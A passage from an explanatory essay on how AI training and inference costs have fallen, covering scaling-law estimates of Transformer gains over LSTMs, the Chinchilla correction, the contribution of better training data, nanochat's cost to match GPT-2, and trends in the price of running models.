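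*L* = 1.9 + *A*/*C*^α.

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Setting two of these losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with *C* operations:

*G*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(α_T/α_L − 1),

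where *k* is a constant and α_T and α_L are the exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM. For the early Transformer, the power of *C* is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles its advantage. Within the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy level of loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute used in 2017 gives about 77-fold, somewhat more than the 60-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed to the same switch.

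If two designs had the same α, the power of *C* would be zero and the saving would be constant. The early and modern Transformers come close, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as reducing compute by the same factor at every scale. Even the small difference in α, between 0.089 and 0.093, would roughly double that factor by the scale of 2023's training runs, if the difference is real.

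The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on making models larger. Their formula called for 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text for ten times the compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and text should increase by the same factor, about 3.2, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Later studies traced the error to Kaplan's small experiments, which left some parameters out of the count and used the same warm-up period for every run.

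Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed Chinchilla's equation was right, worked out the loss that Kaplan's advice would produce, and found how much less compute a developer following Chinchilla would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives a reduction in compute of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. The real reduction may have been smaller, because it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

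### Reconstructing the total

Gundlach and colleagues put the compute of a notable training run in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, they estimate a total gain over the LSTM of

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360,

allowing for rounding. The 352 is the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer sized by Kaplan's advice, and the 3.7 comes from switching to Chinchilla's. The 2.6 covers the gains treated as constant, which are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models and about 1.3-fold for the other changes to the Transformer.

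The factors multiply, so comparing their shares of the total requires a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the first two make up 88% of the total (91% in an earlier version of the paper), and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone makes up 72%.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Better data and better tokenization could account for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of the total because the estimates of their effects were so uncertain, but a 3-fold gain from data and a 1.68-fold gain from tokenization would reduce the gap to about 1.3-fold.

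Small developers gained far less from the same inventions. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better methods made training perhaps 20 times more efficient over the whole period, while a decade of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density, would make hardware about 32 times more efficient.

The total depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had less than a two-hundredth as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, and the researchers extended the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485-fold if the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. The LSTM exponent is also less certain than the Transformer one, because researchers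 have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs.

The paper's estimate of the total gain changed considerably in revision. The earlier version put it above 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations. The current curves imply roughly 6,600-fold at that scale, so the larger amount of compute explains only part of the difference between the two versions. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the extrapolation heroic, but accepted that scale-dependent gains probably explain much of the progress he and others had measured.

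### How one invention can look like continuing progress

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who train mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and change nothing else. Compute in notable training runs grew about 4.1-fold a year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so in this example it grows every year, by 63% according to the paper's calculation. The mixture-of-experts models' advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2-fold.

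The table assumes that the first model has a 100-fold advantage over an LSTM.

| Year | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 433-fold | 2-fold |

Both columns are correct, but the first is misleading as a measure of what a fixed capability costs. Nobody ever trained an LSTM to the level that a Transformer reaches with 10²² operations, so nobody ever paid what that would have cost. The Transformer made that level affordable for the first time. For abilities that LSTMs already had, costs dropped once, when developers switched to Transformers. A scale-dependent invention therefore lowers the cost of each level of ability once, and by more at higher levels.

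There is still evidence of progress since 2017. A commenter on Steve Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the data behind the fitted law include many models from after 2018 that used different amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should in principle have shown no progress, although the result is noisy because compute and release date are closely correlated. The direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi, both already Transformers, also showed progress, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain this progress, though Chinchilla's correction and better data may explain part of it.

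### Ceilings on engineering savings

Some engineering work makes training cheaper without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, made some training setups about three times faster by reorganising a Transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. Gundlach and colleagues count only operations, so their total leaves out such savings.

Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argued in February 2026 that these "optimizations" cannot add up to an exponential trend, because each removes a limited amount of waste. A chip cannot do useful work more than 100% of the time, and a stored number cannot take up less than one bit. He guessed that engineers using unchanged hardware might speed up a first rough program 20-fold, and perhaps another 3-fold many months later, but could not keep gaining a factor of ten every two years.

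A commenter on the post collected figures on how much of the chips' theoretical speed each training run used, and these figures support the claimed ceiling.

| Training run | Year | Share of theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

When training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, even perfect engineering could cut its cost by only another factor of 2.5. That share has hardly risen because chips in larger clusters spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers have to keep recovering that time. Their work lets developers use larger clusters and newer chips, but it doesn't make repeating an old training run much cheaper each year.

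Byrnes used the same argument to question Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year. Byrnes considered it implausible because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers. But Amodei was describing the current rate and put the 2020 rate at 1.68-fold, so compounding 4-fold over seven years overstates his claim. Byrnes replied that Amodei's description of frequent small gains, occasional 2-fold gains and rare 10-fold gains still implied at least 3,000-fold.

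He suspected double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, drops to 40% when it buys more chips, and then has its engineers restore the 60%. The company might count their work as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but the larger cluster is already counted in its compute budget, and each useful operation costs the same as it did the year before. Amodei might also have included better data in his figure, which would make it more plausible.

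Byrnes himself estimated that changes to the core training method, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings, had improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He stressed that he had no experience training language models. A commenter also objected, listing more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the paper's researchers replied that these were outside its scope because the study ended in 2023.

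### Measurements of newer methods

One experiment covers part of the later period. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using published recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. A recipe here covers the model's design, optimizer and training settings, but not its data. Moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1.24-fold a year, which is close to Byrnes's guess.

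Patel and Han caution that their runs were too small to show scale-dependent gains. They also argue that many changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures such as runaway parameter updates. An experiment that measures savings at a fixed, small scale misses this benefit.

Researchers can easily overestimate a new method, as they have with optimizers. Several groups claimed that their optimizers trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate (the overall step size) in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When all the optimizers were carefully tuned, AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the best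 ones at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion.

The best optimizers in those tests, including Muon and SOAP, adjust whole tables of parameters together instead of treating each parameter separately. Evidence on how their savings scale is mixed. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of up to a 2-fold saving for Muon, but reports that the saving in data shrinks as models grow. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Nvidia on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP still outperformed AdamW, and they still worked well when the model processed up to 100 million tokens between updates, while AdamW got worse. Processing more tokens per update lets developers spread training over more chips, so the new optimizers may be worth more to the largest developers than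 their savings in tokens suggest.

Mixture-of-experts models are a stronger candidate for a large recent gain. They divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes experiments with more than 300 models. One with 17.5 billion parameters was over seven times as compute-efficient as its dense equivalent, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a twofold gain.

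Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts the 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and cites another study that found 20-fold at 10²⁰. The two estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Replacing 2-fold with 7-fold would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 11,800-fold, though part of that increase would come from recipes that developers did not have in 2023. The saving in money is also smaller than the saving in operations if the model needs more memory and communication between chips, two factors that *Towards Greater Leverage* leaves for later work.

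Researchers are also replacing parts of the Transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model in which three of every four layers use a newer kind of fixed-size memory, similar in principle to an LSTM's, and the fourth is a standard Transformer layer. In tests on models with 60 million to 760 million parameters, the hybrid needed less data and less compute than a pure Transformer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that a related design reached a lower loss than standard Transformers across a range of compute budgets, and that a ratio of seven simplified layers to one standard layer worked well at large budgets. These results suggest developers can still improve on the Transformer's basic design, but don't yet show a gain as large as the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

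### Whether large inventions have kept arriving

The largest recent change was the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models such as o1 and R1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning had about the same effect as a 10-fold increase in the compute used to train the base model, although reasoning models cost more to run.

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, because DeepSeek's early attempts suggested that it works poorly on small models. But no one has measured how the saving changes with compute, partly because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result.

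Large inventions have kept arriving, but irregularly. A generous count for 2012 to 2026 includes the Transformer, Chinchilla's correction to earlier scaling laws, efficient mixture-of-experts models and reasoning. If such inventions arrive at random, four in 14 years is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from one every 13 years to one every year and a half. A forecaster can't tell from so wide a range whether another will come this decade.

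The rate of discovery may itself depend on compute. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent invention is easier to recognise in large experiments, where its advantage is greater. A badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, but in a small test the difference might have looked like better tuning. Small tests can also make an idea look too promising. In Ho's review for Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers who stopped increasing their training compute would then gain less from existing inventions and might also find fewer new ones. Forethought adds that past rates are a weak guide, because the methods that become useful at much larger scales could be more or less valuable than those found so far.

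## What better training data contributes

Developers can also improve the text that a model learns from, which tests of new designs and optimizers don't cover. If a model learns twice as much from each token about the skills a benchmark measures, it can reach the same score at the same size with half the tokens, and so half the compute.

### Turning web pages into training data

Most training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each step in processing those pages helps. It used the same training recipe for every model of a given size and changed only the training text. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

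The first step is to extract the text from each page's code. Using a stricter extraction program instead of Common Crawl's own text files raised the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 24.1. The second step is to remove duplicates, so that the model doesn't waste compute on repeated passages or memorise them. Two ways of doing this gave nearly identical scores.

The third step is filtering. Li and colleagues trained a simple program, which looks only at words and pairs of words, to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from as many random web pages. They then used it to score every page and kept the top 10%. This worked better than six other filters, including one that used a language model to judge whether each page was helpful. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and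 41.0 when they were a mix of instruction-and-answer pairs and popular Reddit explanations.

Developers also create text. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites the developers of Kimi K2, who had a language model reword material on general knowledge and maths. Training on the reworded versions worked better than training repeatedly on the originals. Other developers pay experts to write questions and worked solutions. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge put the revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Expert work can reduce the compute a model needs without making the model cheaper overall, because the developer pays people instead of renting chips.

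### How much datasets differ

Li and colleagues compared public datasets by training 7-billion-parameter models on about 140 billion tokens of each.

| Dataset | Main method of selection | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Hand-written rules | 34.2 |
| Dolma-V1 | Rules, plus sources such as Wikipedia | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | Rules, plus sources such as Wikipedia | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | Rules and removal of duplicates | 36.9 |
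| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational value | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Classifier for text resembling good answers | 44.1 |

Training on twice as many FineWeb-Edu tokens raised the score only to 41.9. Li and colleagues' DCLM-Baseline dataset therefore cut the compute needed to reach that score by more than half.

A longer training run gave a larger saving in compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with added code and maths scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% with 6.6 times as much compute. This saving is less certain because the newer model is slightly worse and the two differ in more than their data.

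The saving also depends on the test. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline used about a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B. It beat Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU, roughly matched it on CORE and fell 2.3 points behind on a wider set of 53 tests. Li and colleagues checked whether leaked test questions explained their results on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by removing the overlaps they could find, and scores did not fall.

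Small experiments can guide work on training data. Across ten ways of preparing data, the scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, and the correlation reached 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest runs take 26 GPU-hours each, so a group with little money can search for better datasets.

### Data against methods

Millidge argues that forecasters who divide AI progress into compute and algorithms credit algorithms with gains that come mostly from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Llama 2 in design and training method, yet far more capable. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes vast amounts of machine-written maths, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares Qwen3 to a child coached for an exam from birth,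 and Llama 2 to one who has had no coaching. Llama 2 could probably still answer more questions about obscure internet forums, but nobody tests models on that subject.

If he is right, some of the measured saving comes from matching the training data to the test. That saving would be real for users who want exactly the skills tested, but it would overstate how far the cost of general ability has fallen.

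Millidge proposed a direct check that holds compute fixed and combines old and new training recipes with old and new data. Patel and Han did much the same in September 2026 with seven recipes and seven datasets, both from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. They tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten tests that are mostly multiple-choice.

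At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold compared with the oldest, or 1.51-fold a year. The newest recipe cut it only 3.7-fold.

The two improvements seem nearly independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about a third of that compute. Adding one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer can mostly adopt new data without changing the recipe. The joint saving in compute is smaller than the product of the separate savings, however. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This can happen even when the effects on test scores add up, because the same rise in score may take more compute at a higher level. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once.

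Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its training text carefully, whereas a large one can train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger, more ordinary collection. The saving from better data may therefore shrink as compute grows, while the Transformer's saving increases. DCLM-Baseline used about 10,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and its result suggests that the saving from data doesn't vanish quickly.

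The measured benefit of better data also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a later dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and program code, did worse than OpenWebText in the experiment. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Different data would probably do better on programming tests.

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, which may miss much of what better data contributes. Training on educational pages can make a model much better at exam questions without making it much better at predicting typical web text. In a reply to Millidge's post, one of the paper's researchers stressed that the paper does not explain improvements in ability more broadly, and does not claim that better data must account for the gains it left unexplained.

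An older comparison shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better data and better methods without an experiment. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same HellaSwag scores. The commenter took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set held 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which the other two used. Either explanation could be right, and under both, DeepMind had an advantage that outsiders had not matched two years later.

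### Matching GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 offers a long record of the cost of one fixed ability. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At the price of $8 per chip-hour, this cost

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000.

In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat passed GPT-2's CORE score of 25.65 after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73 at a rental price of about $24 an hour for all eight. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

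Both figures are rental prices for one successful run, excluding experiments and data preparation. Karpathy took GPT-2's training details from a 2019 Reddit thread and a published description of the model. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he attributes the lower cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guessed at a split:

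| Cause | Guessed factor | Share of the fall on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better training methods | 5 | 25% |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor has some support, since it follows from Epoch AI's estimate that computing per dollar grows 30% a year. Byrnes offered the other factors as a plausible way to reach 600 and says he did not check them in detail. Patel and Han's experiment provides a partial check, because nanochat used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, only about four times their largest budget. Their separate savings from data and recipes multiply to 44, close to Byrnes's 8 × 5 = 40. But if the joint saving was 15-fold, as they measured directly, hardware and optimization would have to account for the remaining 40-fold instead of 15-fold.

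The cost has kept falling, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records the project's fastest runs. The costs below assume the same $24 an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Training time | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 hours | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | $70 | Less precise but faster arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text between parameter updates |
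| 3 March | 2.02 hours | $48 | New dataset, ClimbMix |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes found by AI agents working on their own |

By March, the cost had fallen about 1,000-fold since 2019. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), a log from June, gives a record time of 1.65 hours, or about $40, but the figure is weak evidence because an AI model wrote the log.

The switch to ClimbMix came with the largest drop in the table, about 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy had earlier tried several other datasets, including DCLM, and each gave worse results than FineWeb-Edu. But Li and colleagues found that DCLM-Baseline performed much better than FineWeb-Edu. Their models were much bigger, and Karpathy's settings may have suited the dataset he had tuned them on, so a dataset that works best in one project can do poorly in another.

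ClimbMix may also suit CORE unusually well. To make it, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025, *CLIMB*) sorted text into clusters by meaning, trained small models on different mixtures of the clusters, and used the results to predict which mixtures to try next. Their search aimed for high scores on practice questions from PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, three of the tests in CORE. They did not use the final test questions, but a model trained on a mixture chosen this way should do better on CORE than on unrelated tests.

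The scores are noisy as well. Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times and got scores from 25.1 to 26.8. The average beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs did not.

### Help from stronger models

Nanochat's falling cost depended partly on a much stronger model, which helped to choose its training text rather than supplying answers to learn from, as Alpaca's teacher did. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how FineWeb-Edu, the dataset nanochat used in January, was made. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used most of these scores to train a small classifier, which then scored all 15 trillion tokens of a larger dataset, FineWeb. Filtering by the classifier's scores left 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on a rival dataset,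 Matrix.

Running the classifier took 6,000 chip-hours on H100s. At nanochat's rate of $3 per chip-hour, this comes to $18,000, about 250 times the $73. As with Alpaca's base model, this is a one-time cost, and every later user gets the dataset free.

The small classifier was itself made by distillation, since it learned to imitate Llama's scores. This made the filter affordable. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the cost of having a language model label all of FineWeb-Edu, which is less than a tenth the size of FineWeb, at about $46 million.

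A stronger judge seems to give better labels. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the same method to German text, where judges with 27 and 32 billion parameters did worse on average than one with 70 billion. Even a strong judge has faults that the classifier copies. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas tested. On pages where the rewriting made the most difference, people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's.

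No experiment has isolated how much of nanochat's saving depends on Llama's judgments, but Li and colleagues' tests of a different filter give a rough indication. When the filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, web pages and books, the model scored 37.5 on CORE, slightly above the 36.9 that RefinedWeb achieved with hand-written rules. Using instruction data and Reddit explanations as examples raised the score to 41.0. AI models wrote most of the instruction data, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, but people wrote the Reddit posts, so the gain can't all be due to AI.

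The help from stronger models is also more durable here than in distillation through a paid service. Llama 3 70B has open weights and FineWeb-Edu is public, so no company can withdraw either from people who already have copies. However, a new saving of this kind may need a model that is better at judging training data.

### Whether better data can keep lowering costs

Filtering can reduce the amount of training data needed only up to a limit. Suppose a tenth of all web text contains everything a test requires, and the rest contains nothing useful for it. A perfect filter then cuts the number of tokens needed 10-fold, and no later filter can save any more. Patel and Han, who selected most of the datasets in their experiment from the same source, Common Crawl, note that developers can gain only so much from this method.

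Developers have enough text to reproduce abilities that earlier models already had. Nanochat's January run used about 8.8 billion tokens, less than 1% of FineWeb-Edu, so its developers could still be far more selective. Scarcity affects the most capable models first. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, but DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues selected from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, contains only 3.8 trillion. A developer who wanted 15 trillion tokens of that quality would have to repeat the dataset about four times or accept worse pages.

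Creating new data avoids this limit but costs money. Millidge describes companies that pay doctors and researchers to write out their reasoning, and that build copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise tasks. One reply to his post describes a repeating process in which a company finds a skill its models lack, builds tasks that teach it, and adds them to the next training run. The reply suggests this could continue until AI has transformed most of the economy. Millidge expects covering every skill this way to be slow and extremely expensive. He thinks spending on such data may be growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year, though he says he lacks the figures to be sure. Savings of this kind follow a conditional trend, because someone must pay for each new set of tasks and competitors often get the benefit only by copying the finished model.

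Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it in a future where AI systems do most AI research and each advance speeds up the next. It distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality, and coverage, where existing data has no examples of some skills. It accepts that limited quantity and quality already reduce the gains from training base models on more text. But better algorithms achieve the same ability with less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments, so progress in algorithms doesn't have to wait for more text.

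Improving data quality is a harder problem. Past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the best work that people can produce, by discarding poor text or paying experts. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to produce better data themselves, by thinking for longer or by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought expects this to make each further advance harder by about the same amount, which would slow progress once but not halt it. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the time such a period of rapid progress takes.

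This argument is about systems that do not yet exist, and it assumes that AI can learn well from AI-generated data. Forethought notes that purely AI-generated data often works worse than a mixture that includes human writing. It also points to evidence that could settle part of the question sooner, from fields where training data is already close to the level of the best human experts. If progress there has not slowed, the limit on human-quality data matters less than Forethought fears.

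## Why running a model of given ability gets cheaper

Better training data also lets a smaller model reach a given score, and a smaller model costs less per use. The price of inference depends partly on things that training doesn't affect, such as how busy the chips are and the seller's profit margin.

### What makes up the price of an answer

The price of a completed task is roughly

*T* × *F* × (*h*/*u*) × (1 + *m*).

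*T* is the number of tokens the model reads and writes. *F* is the number of operations per token, about two for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token). *h* is the cost of an operation on a chip running at full speed, *u* is the share of that speed the seller achieves, and *m* is the seller's markup.

A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 10% of that speed, the answer costs the seller about a hundredth of a cent. Companies usually quote prices per million tokens, and with a 50% markup that price would be about 17 cents. A reasoning model of the same size might write 10,000 tokens to answer the same question, so at the same price per token its answer would cost ten times as much.

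### Savings and their ceilings

The number of active parameters matters most to the cost of running a model, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT explained in a 2025 post, because it determines how many operations each token requires and how much data the chip has to fetch from memory. Small models have become much more capable. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) cited a 1-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, and he attributed the improvement mainly to longer training. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, costs about as much to run as LLaMA 7B and scores 66.2% on MMLU instead of 35.1%, but Meta used about 18 times as much compute to train it. Part of the saving therefore comes from spending more on training. Nobody has established how small a model with a given reasoning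 ability can be.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8x7B uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion, but the seller still needs enough memory for all of them. The design also seems to help less in small models, perhaps because each expert has to be a certain size to be useful.

Lowering numerical precision can cut costs only so far. Appenzeller expected sellers to move from 16 bits per parameter to 4, for a gain of at least 4-fold. Since a parameter can't take up less than one bit, the number of bits could then fall at most another 4-fold. The gain also depends on hardware, because older chips can't calculate efficiently with such short numbers.

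Batching means processing several users' requests together. To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, and with a single user it sits idle most of the time while they load. The hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can therefore write 200 tokens a second for one user, which uses only 0.4% of its capacity for calculation. With 25 users, each read of the parameters produces 25 tokens, so the chip reaches the 10% assumed above and the cost per token falls 25-fold. Using the chip's full capacity would cut the cost at most 250-fold, but in practice the limit is lower because each conversation needs its own memory and large batches make users wait.

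Speculative decoding also uses this idle capacity. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8 and the small model drafts four at a time, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model adds itself. At that acceptance rate, longer drafts can't raise the average above five. A seller that runs large batches has little idle capacity left, so the gains from batching and speculative decoding don't fully multiply.

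A seller can cut its markup only until the price equals the cost, unless it is willing to lose money. Of these components, only smaller models and cheaper hardware have no obvious nearby limit.

### Early estimates

Appenzeller used old prices from the Internet Archive to find the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 this was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, the price had fallen about 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 12-fold a year. Appenzeller thought the fall might slow because some of its causes, such as lower precision, might not continue.

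GPT-3's 2021 price is a high starting point because no other model on sale could match its score. OpenAI cut the price to $20 in September 2022, which accounts for a factor of three in the 1,000-fold fall and did not require a newer model.

Epoch AI's 2025 price study covered six tests and several levels of ability on each test. For each level, the researchers identified the models that reached it for less than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 40-fold a year.

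The highest of these rates are based on short periods. The 900-fold rate is based on four prices for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond: $7.50 in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. The rates of about 9-fold are for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at general knowledge or programming, and cover about a year and a half. Epoch AI found that the fastest falls all began after January 2024 and warned that they might not last. Developers had also become more likely to tailor their models to the tests.

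The study left out reasoning models because comparing them with other models by price per token would be misleading. It also didn't measure why prices fell. Epoch AI considered shrinking profit margins a possible cause but found no clear evidence of them. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) interpreted the falling prices as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

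### The price of running a whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two causes in *The Price of Progress*. They also compared models by the price of running an entire test instead of the price per token, so that a model that writes more tokens counts as more expensive. They took token counts from Epoch AI and prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they used the lowest price any seller offered.

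They fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) + β₂*t* + remainder,

where *y* is the model's score and *t* is the date in years. The β₁ term adjusts for the fact that better models cost more, so β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. An estimate of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main estimates cover only models on the price-performance frontier, so they exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Besides GPQA Diamond, the tests were SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix faults in real software, and a set of practice problems for the AIME maths competition.

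| Test | Models included | Price points | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 35 | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 135 | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 72 | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| AIME practice | Frontier, all | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
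| AIME practice | Frontier, open-weight | 30 | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| AIME practice | All | 109 | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
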